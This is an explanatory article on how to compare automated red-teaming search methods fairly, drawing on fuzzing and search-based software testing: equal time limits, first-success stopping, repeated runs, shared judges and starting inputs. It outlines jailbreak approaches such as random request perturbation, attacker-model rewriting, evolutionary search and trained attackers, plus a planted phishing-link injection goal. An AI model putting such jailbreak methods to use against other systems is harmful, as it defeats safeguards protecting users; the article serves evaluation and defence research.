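# Equal time limits and stopping at the first success when comparing automated red-teaming search methods

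## Search methods for finding model failures, and why comparing them is hard

Automated red teaming uses software to search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. The model may give an insulting reply, leak a telephone number or help with a crime. If it acts on a user's behalf, it may obey an instruction that a stranger has planted in a web page. Developers want to find such faults before the public does, but hand-written tests are expensive and few. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) described an early alternative. One language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive.

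Many other methods have followed, and the papers that introduce them usually rank them against older ones by how often, or how quickly, they find a failure. These rankings can depend on how the experimenter set up the comparison, because the methods rely partly on chance and do not all use the same resources.

### The search loop

A search method works on one test goal at a time, that is, on one specific misbehaviour that the tester hopes not to see. In a test case from *AutoPI* (2026), for example, an AI agent has the job of summarising an article and sending it to a colleague, and the test goal is to make the agent send her a phishing link. The model or application under test is the target. Whatever its design, the method then goes round the same loop:

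1. It proposes an input, which may be a question, an edited request, or a piece of text for an agent to come across while it works.
2. It sends the input to the target and receives one response. This exchange is a target call, and it costs time and usually money.
3. A judge decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge may be a fixed rule, a classifier or another language model. Software-testing researchers call it an oracle.
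4. If the judge reports a failure, the search can stop. If not, the method either uses the response and its score to choose the next input or ignores them, and the loop starts again until the budget runs out.

The terms are slightly confusing because a failure of the model is a success for the search. A success is counted whenever the judge reports one, and the judge can be wrong.

A run is one execution of one method on one goal. Each run has its own random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. First-success stopping means ending a run at the first reported failure. It is the default in *AutoPI*, but a tester who wants many failures on one goal can let the loop continue until it has used up its attempts. The time to first success is how long a run takes to reach its first reported failure, measured either in target calls or in wall-clock time, the real time since the run started,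 including waiting.

### Four families of method

The methods differ mainly in how they propose inputs and use the score. The simplest is repeated random sampling, in which earlier attempts don't affect later ones. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to a request, such as altering its capital letters, and sent one variant after another until the judge reported a success or they reached a limit, which was 10,000 attempts in their tests on text.

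Rewriting methods use the results of earlier attempts. A second language model, the attacker model, reads the earlier inputs, the target's responses and the judge's scores, then writes a revised input. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that ran thirty such conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so a goal could require up to 90 target calls.

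Evolutionary search keeps a collection of inputs, alters or combines them to make new ones, and selects which to keep based on their scores. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) mutates inputs it found earlier and stores the results in an archive with a compartment for each type, so that the search doesn't keep producing the same thing. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also combines mutation with explicit requirements for variety, under a fixed limit on calls to the target model.

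Trained attackers do much of their learning before the search begins. The developer trains an attacker model over many rounds, rewarding it for eliciting failures. The untrained question-writer of Perez and colleagues drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time. Their most heavily optimised one did so more than 40% of the time, although 78% of its questions contained the same word. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an OpenAI attacker model of the same name against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. This training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

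The families overlap. GPT-Red also revises its inputs during a run, as rewriting methods do, and Hughes and colleagues got better results when they combined random sampling with other techniques.

Software testing researchers have long used similar methods. Search-based software engineering, which Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Search-Based Software Engineering in the Landscape of AI Foundation Models*, date to 2001, treats an engineering problem as a search. The engineer chooses a way to represent candidate solutions, a fitness function that scores them, and operators that make new candidates from old ones. In red teaming, the candidates are inputs, the fitness is some measure of how close the target came to failing, and the operators are edits or rewrites. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language-model applications. The search methods used in software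 testing were also randomized, and researchers there were working on fair comparisons long before anyone used such methods to test chatbots.

### What an attack success rate measures

Red-teaming papers mostly report an attack success rate, or ASR. The name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, it is in fact the share of test goals on which the method succeeded, however many attempts that took. With m goals and a budget B for each,

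ASR@B = (number of goals with at least one success within budget B) / m.

The budget may be measured in target calls, seconds or money. A success curve plots this share against the budget spent.

The 3.7% reported by Perez and colleagues is a share of individual questions, so it is not an ASR in this sense and doesn't measure how many separate goals a search would have reached. Hughes and colleagues did measure success by goal, using 159 goals, and their results show how much the budget matters. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a single attempt with the unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% of goals. Random sampling reached 41% with 100 attempts per goal and 78% with 10,000. A paper could correctly report any of these numbers as its success rate.

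A larger budget can also change which method is ahead. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the random changes of Hughes and colleagues and a rival method, ADV-LLM, against GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM was ahead with one attempt per goal but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. Differences in budget are one reason published attack success rates are often not comparable.

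### Why the time to first success is random

Chance affects the search in at least two ways. The method may pick its inputs at random, and the target usually picks its words at random, so the same input can fail on one call and succeed on the next. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful inputs to the same model again, the inputs worked only about 20% of the time.

The simplest model of such a search supposes that every target call succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on the calls before it. One call fails with probability 1 − p. All of the first n calls fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success within n calls is what remains:

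P(success within n calls) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Let E be the expected number of calls up to and including the first success. The search always makes at least one call. With probability 1 − p that call fails, and the search starts over with E more calls expected. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If each call takes c seconds, the expected time to the first success is c/p seconds.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, apply the formula to a method that succeeds on 1% of calls (p = 0.01). With 90 calls, it has about a 60% chance of at least one success, although each attempt is no more effective than before. The expected number of calls is 100, but few runs end near it. Half finish within 69 calls, about one in ten finishes within 11, and another one in ten needs more than 229. Chance alone accounts for this roughly twentyfold difference between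 the luckiest and unluckiest tenths of runs.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, make the same point with three hypothetical runs of random software testing. The first failure appears after 24, 2 and 274 tests, so the mean of 100 is not close to any of the three.

A single run of each method is poor evidence of which is better. If one method succeeds on 1% of calls and another on 2%, and each runs once on the same goal until it succeeds, the worse method will need fewer calls about a third of the time. Yet single runs are common in at least one neighbouring field. According to *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), researchers who use language models in an evolutionary search for new algorithms usually run a method with one seed, and sometimes with up to three.

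### When the simple formula fails

The formula is based on the assumptions that p is the same for every goal and stays the same throughout a run, but neither holds in real searches.

Some goals are much harder than others. Suppose each call has a 2% chance of success on half of the goals in a test set and no chance on the other half. The average chance is 1% per call, and the formula with p = 0.01 predicts success on 63% of goals after 100 calls. The true figure is 43%, and it can't exceed 50% at any budget. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, using the average p in the formula overstates the ASR for any budget of more than one call.

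This is why success curves for repeated sampling climb more slowly than the formula predicts. With a single fixed p, the share of goals still unbroken shrinks by a constant factor with every additional call. Feng and colleagues let p vary between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They derive that for large budgets the unbroken share shrinks by a constant factor only with every tenfold increase in calls, which is a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also traces the power laws in such data to averaging over goals. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the exact shape of the curve and argues that its steepness changes gradually as the budget grows. In all three accounts, the chance of success depends on the goal as well as the method, so one value of p cannot describe a whole test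 set.

The other assumption fails whenever a method learns during the run. A rewriting method's tenth input draws on nine earlier responses, so its chance of success need not equal that of the first. The formula then needs a separate probability for each call. If p₁ is the chance on the first call, p₂ the chance on the second given that the first failed, and so on, the chance of success within n calls is

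1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

These probabilities rise during a run when feedback helps, but may fall when the search keeps pursuing an idea that won't work. Wallace and colleagues measured the benefit of feedback using one attacker model with no special training, which made either independent attempts or a sequence of attempts in which it saw each result before trying again. With the same number of target calls, the sequence reached a higher ASR, and its lead grew as the number of calls increased. Because the probabilities can change during a run, Biroli leaves iterative methods out of his model.

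A trained attacker may or may not use the results of earlier calls to choose its next input. If it has finished learning and produces one input after another without looking at the results, its calls on a given goal are independent, and the simple formula applies with a larger p. Counts of target calls don't include the resources used earlier to train it.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to make the later arguments concrete. In this example, we run three search methods against the same target and give each 600 seconds of wall-clock time per goal.

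| Search method | Seconds per target call | Chance of success per call | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 2 | 1% | none |
| Rewriting | 10 | 3% | none |
| Trained attacker | 2 | 10% | 4 hours |

The seconds per call include everything that must happen before the next call can start, including the time the rewriting method's attacker model takes to write its text. Each method makes its calls one at a time. The 4 hours of training happen once, before the first goal, and the attacker can then work on any number of goals. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every call is independent and every goal is equally hard. These assumptions favor the formula and are especially unrealistic for rewriting, whose 3% success rate would in practice change during a run.

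The table does not show which of the three methods is best, because that depends on how the comparison is set up. The methods need the same goals and the same judge, and perhaps the same starting examples. Evaluators must also choose what to limit. A limit of 600 seconds allows the rewriting method far fewer calls than sampling, whereas a limit on calls would not account for how slow the rewriting method's calls are. A run could stop at its first success or continue to the limit and collect any others it finds. Evaluators must also decide whether to count runs that reach 600 seconds without a success, the computation used by the attacker model, and those 4 hours.

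## How software-testing researchers compare randomized search methods

Software-testing researchers typically give every method the same time limit, run it many times on the same problems and, in the simplest case, end each run at its first success. Arcuri and Briand describe a search for a test that makes a program execute one piece of code: "We will stop the algorithm as soon as we find a solution". If the search finds no solution, the run ends at a time limit that depends on how much computing the researchers have available.

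Combined with the practice of later studies, their advice gives the following procedure:

1. Choose the methods to compare, and include random search among them.
2. Give every method the same targets and the same starting material.
3. Run all the methods on the same hardware, with the same number of processor cores.
4. Set one time limit, L, for all of them.
5. Run each method on each target many times, with a new random seed each time.
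6. End a run at its first success and record how long it took. If L arrives first, end the run and record that it had not succeeded.

For each method and target, this gives the times of the successful runs and a success rate, the share of runs that succeeded within L. An ASR is instead a share of goals. The other runs are censored. Researchers know only that a censored run's time to first success is longer than L, so they need statistical methods designed for such data.

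### The random-search baseline

Comparing a method with random search shows whether the method's more sophisticated part improves its results. Arcuri and Briand give the example of an award-winning 2009 paper on automatic bug fixing. Its method evolved patches for faulty programs over ten generations, with 40 candidates in each. The paper reports 100 runs on every program but no comparison with random search. On half of the programs, the method needed an average of 41 evaluations or fewer to find a patch. Since the first 40 candidates were random, Arcuri and Briand conclude that the method typically found these patches before any evolution occurred. These bugs were easy, and random search would probably have done about as well on them.

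In *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?*, Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues compared random and evolutionary search. They ran each method 100 times on each of 1,000 classes (units of code) from open-source Java projects, aiming to execute as many of the code's branches as possible. All the methods were part of one tool, EvoSuite, so that better engineering could not favour one of them. Evolutionary search was better at reaching some complex branches, but its overall advantage was much smaller than the researchers had expected.

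The reason is that the score gave the search no guidance on the vast majority of branches in the study. If a branch runs only when a certain number equals 1, an input of 2 scores better than an input of 6, and the search can move towards 1. If the branch depends on a yes-or-no condition, every wrong input gets the same score and the search must find the right one by chance. Red-teaming methods may face the same difficulty when the judge returns only yes or no. Unless the score separates a near miss from a flat refusal, an evolutionary method has little to select on, and repeated sampling may do just as well.

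Researchers can also make a baseline by removing one part of a method. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, did this with DARWIN, a fuzzer (a program that tests software with many mutated inputs) that uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide which kinds of mutation to apply. When they replaced the evolutionary choice with a random one, they found no statistically significant difference in how much code the fuzzer reached. So they could not show that the evolutionary algorithm helped, though it may have. Wallace and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared independent and sequential attempts by one attacker model, and the feedback in the sequential attempts did help.

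### The number of runs

Repeated runs protect against mistaking luck for a better method, but in 2011 they were still a weak point of software engineering research. Arcuri and Briand checked 107 papers from 2009 and found 16 that used randomized algorithms. Half of the 16 relied on a single run, and only six had at least 30. Five used a statistical test, and none reported a standardized effect size, which measures how large a difference is regardless of the units.

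Arcuri and Briand advise running each method 1,000 times on each problem. They say researchers who cannot do this should explain why and report how long the whole experiment took, since 30 runs are hard to defend if they took less than an hour. They make an exception for tests that take a lot of resources to run, such as those of embedded systems.

The invented example from the previous section shows how a small number of runs can mislead. In 600 seconds, sampling makes 300 calls and succeeds in about 95% of runs, while rewriting makes 60 calls and succeeds in about 84%. If an evaluator ran each method ten times on one goal, rewriting would succeed at least as often as sampling about a third of the time. With 100 runs of each, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

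The usual statistical tests also fail on very small samples. Schloegel and colleagues point out that with three runs per fuzzer, the Mann-Whitney U test, the most common test in the field, can never find a significant difference. The test uses only the order of the results. There are 20 ways to divide six ranked results into two groups of three, and in two of them every result in one group is better than every result in the other. Two equally good fuzzers would therefore produce such a split 10% of the time, which is above the customary 5% threshold.

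### Two conventions for ending a run

Stopping at the first success suits a goal with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a search can reach a particular branch of the code or trigger a failure. Once the search has succeeded, continuing would not change the answer, and the time saved can be used for more runs.

A large program may contain many bugs and its developers would like to know about all of them, so fuzzing researchers tend to run a fuzzer for the full time limit and then count what it found. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* that the fuzzer libFuzzer stops by default when it finds a crash, whereas AFL, another popular fuzzer, keeps looking for different ones. Some fuzzing studies do stop at the first success. Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021), in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, could end each run at the first confirmed crash because they had chosen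 42 programs with exactly one known bug each.

Running to the time limit makes successes hard to count, because thousands of crashes can come from the same bug. Klees and colleagues examined 57,142 inputs that crashed one program. AFL had classed them all as unique because they exercised the code in different ways, but nine bug fixes stopped all the crashes. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found many more "unique" crashes than the original, but in any given run it was only slightly more likely to find more bugs. Stopping at the first success avoids this problem because nobody has to decide whether two successes are the same.

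### The fuzzing guidelines

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers published between 2012 and 2018 and found problems in every one. Seventeen did not state the number of runs, which they took to mean a single run. To see whether such shortcuts could change a conclusion, they spent more than 50,000 hours of processor time comparing AFL with AFLFast. The table lists their main recommendations and results from these experiments. Crash counts are medians unless marked otherwise.

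| Recommendation | Error it guards against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs (they used 30) and a statistical test | Mistaking luck for a real difference | On one program, AFL's best run found 550 crashes and AFLFast's worst found 150, but the medians were 382.5 and 369.5 |
| At least 24 hours per run, with results plotted over time | Stopping before a slower starter has caught up | After 6 hours AFLFast led by 4 crashes to 0; after 24 hours AFL led by 14 to 8 |
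| Several sets of starting files, including an empty file | A winner that depends on the starting point | AFLFast led by 1,239 crashes to 448 from an empty file, but only by 24 to 23 from a valid one |
| Counting known bugs instead of crashes | Rewarding a method for finding one bug many times | The 57,142 crashing inputs and nine fixes |
| A varied set of target programs | A result that holds for only one kind of software | AFLFast was generally better on a set of programming utilities but had no significant advantage on image-processing programs |

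AFLFast was ahead after 6 hours and behind after 24, and both differences were statistically significant. Researchers who ran only six-hour trials to save time would have missed the reversal, and more of those trials would only have made them surer that AFLFast was ahead. Plotting the results over time reveals such a change, and one set of 24-hour runs also supplies the results for every shorter limit. However, the 24-hour figure comes from experience with fuzzers, and there is no particular reason to use it for other kinds of search.

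### What researchers did with the guidelines

Six years later, Schloegel and colleagues checked how well fuzzing papers had followed this advice. They drew 150 at random from the 289 that leading security and software engineering conferences had published between 2018 and 2023. The papers followed the advice on time limits more often than the advice on statistics. Of the 150 papers, 56% included at least one 24-hour experiment, and 27% used less than 23 hours. In 55% of the papers, at least one experiment had fewer than ten runs, 63% of the papers used no statistical test, and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Another 15% used the Mann-Whitney test, but with five runs or fewer.

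Most papers (74%) gave the competing fuzzers equal computing resources, and in 15% the reviewers could not tell. Eight papers did not, and in four of these the new method had extra time to prepare, for example by analysing the program, before its official time began. The four hours of training give the trained attacker in the invented example the same kind of head start. In another of the eight, the researchers gave each fuzzer the same number of executions instead of the same time. Schloegel and colleagues count this as unfair because it favours slow fuzzers, but whether it is unfair depends on which resource is scarce.

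They also tried to reproduce results from eight papers, and could not fully confirm the claims of any. They had picked these papers because something in the evaluation had caught their attention, so the outcome says little about how often fuzzing results fail in general. It does show what can go wrong:

- The paper on FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for the engines that run JavaScript, reported that it covered 16% to 33% more code than its rival Fuzzilli. In the new experiments it covered 2% to 12% less. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli.
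- MemLock, which looks for bugs that exhaust a program's memory, found far more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs. These came from three bugs, and AFL had found four. On another program, MemLock produced the crashes its authors had claimed only under an artificially low memory limit, which the paper did not mention.

Testing methods under equal conditions guards against both kinds of error, but readers can check that the conditions were equal only if researchers publish their settings. Readers could not have learned of the old version or the lowered limit from a table of success rates.

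Schloegel and colleagues now recommend at least ten runs of at least 24 hours each, and longer runs if the fuzzers are still making progress at the end. Ten is far fewer than Arcuri and Briand's 1,000, but they mostly had in mind searches that finish quickly. At 24 hours each, 1,000 runs would take 24,000 machine hours for one method on one program.

### More runs or longer runs

When resources are short, researchers may have to choose between more runs and longer ones. Paaßen and colleagues studied this choice with eight fuzzers and fuzzer configurations, all based on AFL. Each experiment consisted of 30 runs with a 24-hour limit, and every fuzzer had one processor core. The study took more than 280,000 hours of processor time. Paaßen and colleagues recalculated the rankings as if they had made fewer runs or stopped sooner.

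Using fewer runs changed the ranking of the fuzzers. AFL and another variant, FairFuzz, were clearly ahead of AFLFast with ten runs, but the three were level with all 30. Shortening the time limit also changed the ranking, and the researchers concluded that limits under eight hours could mislead for the programs they tested. They advise those with serious resource constraints to prioritise more runs over longer ones. With 240 machine hours for each method on each program, for example, this would mean choosing 30 runs of eight hours over ten runs of 24.

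The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Paaßen and colleagues varied the number and length of runs separately, and did not compare different ways of dividing the same total time. They tested closely related fuzzers on programs simpler than most real software. As the AFL reversal shows, extra runs can't make up for a time limit that is too short for a method that starts slowly, so the advice applies only once the limit is long enough for the methods being compared.

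Extra runs do not make up for having too few targets. When Paaßen and colleagues drew random subsets of their 42 programs, even some subsets of 35 produced a substantially different ranking. This suggests that a red-teaming evaluator with a fixed budget should be wary of running a method hundreds of times on only a few goals.

### A language model joins the comparison

Equal time limits are easy to enforce on conventional tools, which can usually stop at any moment and return their results so far. They are harder to enforce on tools that use language models. In *Test Wars*, Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella (2025) compared three tools that write tests for Java code. EvoSuite uses evolutionary search. Kex analyses the conditions in the code and calculates inputs that satisfy them. TestSpark prompts a language model to write the tests, then sends errors back to the model for correction.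 They ran each tool ten times on each of 136 classes, with a limit of 120 seconds, in line with competitions in the field.

TestSpark could not work within the other tools' two-minute limit because it depends on the model's replies, and the model either produces a test that compiles or does not. In preliminary trials it took two to three minutes per class on average. The researchers accepted this as comparable, although three minutes is 50% more time than the other tools had.

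Extra time cannot explain the comparisons that TestSpark lost. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, TestSpark executed 38% of the lines of code on average, against 39% for Kex and 46% for EvoSuite. It reproduced none of the known bugs, while the other tools reproduced 6% to 7%. These results are therefore still evidence of what that model could do. TestSpark did win the most class-by-class comparisons on mutation score, the share of small, deliberately planted faults that the tests catch, and the extra time may have contributed to those wins. The limit was tight for a conventional tool too, since 120 seconds was not always enough for Kex's more intensive analysis.

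A red-teaming search is easier to stop than TestSpark because it consists of many separate target calls. If the evaluator checks the clock before each call, a run can exceed its limit only by the length of its last call, which is at most 10 seconds in 600 in the invented example. The overshoot becomes serious when a single step is long compared with the limit, such as when an attacker model reasons for several minutes before proposing anything.

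### What carries over to red teaming

Much of the software-testing procedure applies to automated red-teaming with only a change of terms. Repeated sampling can serve as the random-search baseline. Evaluators can give every method the same goals, judge and limit, repeat the runs, and publish the settings.

Other parts rest on assumptions that are safer in software testing, one of which is that calls are cheap. Making the 1,000 runs that Arcuri and Briand advise on each of the 159 goals that Hughes and colleagues used would take 15.9 million target calls for a single method, at an average of 100 calls per run. At one cent per call, that would cost $159,000. Red-teaming comparisons will often have to use far fewer runs per goal, as in the tests of embedded systems for which Arcuri and Briand made their exception.

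A time limit also assumes that the researchers control the machine. Paaßen and colleagues always tested a given program on the same hardware configuration, so every fuzzer run on that program had the same computing power. A red-teaming method often sends its calls over the internet to a company's servers, so its measured time also includes network delays and waiting for other customers' requests. Two methods given the same 600 seconds may then receive quite different amounts of service.

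Finally, the procedure relies on an oracle that is nearly always right. A crash is hard to mistake, and Paaßen and colleagues checked each one by running the same input on a repaired version of the program, which should not crash. Red-teamers have no repaired version of a language model to test against, and their judge may misclassify a harmless reply as a failure. Under first-success stopping, one such error ends the run and counts as a success. A method that often causes these errors would therefore appear fast.

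## The same failure, the same judge and the same starting material

An equal time limit makes a comparison fair only if every method stops at the same kind of failure. If one method can stop at a weak sign of failure while another must produce a clear one, the first will look faster even if both search equally well. The methods also need the same starting inputs and the same freedom to change them, or one search algorithm may look better because its task was easier.

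### A driving test with two collision detectors

The clearest example comes from self-driving car tests. In 2023, Haq and colleagues introduced MORLOT, a tester that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to try to make a simulated car break six requirements, including staying in its lane, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules. MORLOT controls the vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather. With a limit of 4 hours per run, it found more violations than random search.

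Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment and got the published results. But they found a setting in the code, at first undocumented, that controlled how the software detected violations. The software could use the simulator's own sensors, which register a collision directly, or it could calculate the distance between two objects and report a collision when this reached zero. MORLOT used the sensors, while random search, under the default setting, used only the distances. When the sensors registered a collision, the calculated distance was usually close to zero but had not reached it, so these collisions were not counted for random search.

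The researchers then ran MORLOT and both versions of random search 20 times in each of three scenarios, which took 720 hours of computing. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Scenario | MORLOT | Random search with sensors | Random search without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

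With the sensors, random search broke about as many of the six requirements as MORLOT, and statistical tests found no significant difference. Much of the original gap came from collisions with the vehicle in front. The sensors recorded an average of 9.2 of these per run for random search in the left-turn scenario, but without the sensors it was credited with none in any scenario.

Giamattei and colleagues also investigated why learning had not helped. MORLOT stored what it learned in a table with one row for each exact situation, described by 19 numbers. The same situation hardly ever recurred, so MORLOT could rarely use what it had stored. They replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, and gave the tester a single aim, a collision with the vehicle in front. Under the same time limit, and with the sensors on for every method, the redesigned tester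 caused about twice as many of these collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn. On the left turn it caused significantly fewer than random search, because it had learned manoeuvres that earned a reward for getting close to the car but seldom ended in a crash there.

Red-teaming comparisons can go wrong in the same way, because many search methods use their own judge to decide when to stop. Scoring all the final responses with a common judge afterwards only partly fixes this. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the judge that stops a search also affects which responses exist for a later judge to assess. Suppose a method's own lenient judge ends a run after 20 calls, and the common judge then rejects the result. The method might have found a real failure on its fiftieth call if the run had continued. The common judge therefore has to decide when each search stops,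 though a method can still use its own scores to choose its next input.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities behind the two rates be worth comparing even if researchers could measure them perfectly. The second, measurement validity, requires that the rates measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

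One of their examples is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for a rival, GCG, against the same version of Llama 2. Their method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the target picks its words. It tried 49 settings and drew eight responses with each, for a total of 392 per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge. GCG, which repeatedly adjusts a string of characters added to the request, ran for 500 steps, but the researchers collected only one response, to the final version.

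If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses give a 98% chance of at least one success. The two published rates aren't directly comparable, because one is based on the best of 392 responses and the other on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test: take 392 of the 500 versions that GCG produced and count a goal as reached if any of them worked. They show that the published figures are not enough to tell which method is better, but they don't show that GCG would have won.

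They also tested how much the settings contributed. At all but the most random settings, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time on average, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. Most of the apparent benefit of changing the settings therefore depended on having many attempts.

The second condition concerns what counts as a failure. A method that gets an answer to a harmless question has not found one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of supposedly harmful requests from another study. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break the developer's rules in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven. Driving researchers have a similar problem with crashes that no driver could have avoided. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) counts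 a collision as valid only if the other vehicle left the car enough room to react, and discards the rest.

Even with well-chosen goals, the judge makes mistakes. Let a be the true success rate when each goal gets one response. If the judge catches a share t of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the other responses, the expected reported rate is

ta + f(1 − a).

Suppose two methods both succeed on half of their goals, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses to each correctly. If it flags 90% of the first method's successful attacks and 30% of its unsuccessful ones, the reported success rate is 60%. If it flags 76% and 16% for the second method, the reported rate is 46%. The first method then appears 14 points better only because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two methods.

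Such differences between methods do occur. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, including one that translates the request into a language rare in training data. This attack ranked first, with a success rate of 96%, when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model scored the content of the answers. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one target and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found that they differed by up to 25% on particular attacks.

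The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking of targets. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same responses from two Llama models under attack. One judge reported success rates of 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer one, while another reported 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The second judge counted many of the newer model's refusals as successful attacks, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or weapons, because it read the response without the request and flagged the subject matter. Evaluators therefore need to use the same judge for every method and also check its errors separately for each one.

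### Search space and starting inputs

A search method combines an algorithm, which decides what to try next, with a search space, the set of inputs it may try. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) measured the two separately for an older kind of attack, which swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier mislabels the text. The search space depends on where the synonyms come from and how much the meaning may change. Looser rules allow more texts that fool the classifier, which makes the search easier for any algorithm.

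The search space had a large effect. A simple greedy search, which makes the best available swap at each step, fooled the same classifier on 39.5% of customer reviews in one search space, 63.2% in another and 93.2% in a third. Within any one of these spaces, the best and worst of ten algorithms differed by at most about 24 percentage points. Yet researchers who proposed a new algorithm had often changed the search space as well, then credited the algorithm with the improvement. For this reason, TextAttack's *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, a guide for users of the toolkit Yoo and colleagues used, advises against comparing published attacks in their packaged form.

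In red teaming, the search space is everything a method may change. One method may reword a single request while another writes a whole conversation or plants text in a document that an agent will read. The 2023 comparison with GCG also had this mismatch, since one method changed the target's settings and the other changed the text.

Sometimes the wider search space is the new idea, so it makes no sense to forbid it. The evaluator can then give random search the same space to see what the algorithm adds. Humeniuk and colleagues first trained another vehicle to provoke crashes, then used an evolutionary search to vary the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and lanes. Under the same total budget, this found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained vehicle alone. For comparison, they also varied the starting conditions at random. For one of the two driving systems they tested, random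 variation already improved on the trained vehicle alone, so part of the gain came from having more starting conditions. For the other, only the evolutionary version was significantly better than the trained vehicle alone.

Starting inputs need the same care, as Klees and colleagues found when they changed their fuzzers' starting files. A red-teaming method that starts with a library of attacks known to work has an advantage over one that starts with the plain request. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) started each of their five runs with the same 97 requests and gave each run 20 minutes. Evaluators comparing methods can likewise give them all the same library, or none.

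The target's configuration also has to match for a new method to be compared fairly with an old result. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model in several reasonable setups, which differed slightly in how the software formatted messages, filtered inputs and stored numbers. The success rate varied from 71% to 85%. When they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, the rate fell to 47%.

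### How first-success stopping magnifies judge errors

Suppose that a target never fails on a certain goal, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its responses. If each method sent one input, this would hardly matter. Under first-success stopping, every further call gives the judge another chance to make the mistake that ends the run. If the errors are independent and equally likely on every call, the chance of a false report within n calls is

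1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

In the invented example, sampling's 300 calls would produce a false report 78% of the time, and rewriting's 60 calls would do so 26% of the time. Neither method has found a real failure, but sampling looks three times as successful because it is faster.

The judge's errors still matter when the target can fail. Suppose the judge catches every real failure, and call any response it flags a hit. Each sampling call has a 1% chance of producing a real hit and a 0.495% chance (0.99 × 0.005) of producing a false one, so 0.495 / 1.495, or 33%, of first hits are false. The table gives the same calculation for all three methods, using the success rates from the original example in the last column.

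| Search method | Calls in 600 seconds | Chance of a false report if the target never fails | Share of first hits that are false if it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 300 | 78% | 33% |
| Rewriting | 60 | 26% | 14% |
| Trained attacker | 300 | 78% | 4% |

The judge's errors help sampling most, because it has the lowest success rate per call, and they make it look faster than it is. Without a time limit, sampling would take 200 seconds on average to find a real failure, but only 134 to get its first hit, real or false. For rewriting, the average drops only from 333 seconds to 287. The problem gets worse on difficult goals. If sampling had a 0.1% chance of success per call, 83% of its first hits would be false.

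Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge may misclassify one particular form of refusal that the target uses on only a few goals. It would then report false successes on those goals almost at once and none on the others, so extra calls would add fewer false successes than the formula predicts. But a method that uses the judge's scores to choose its next input can drift towards responses that the judge misclassifies, which would make errors more common as the run goes on.

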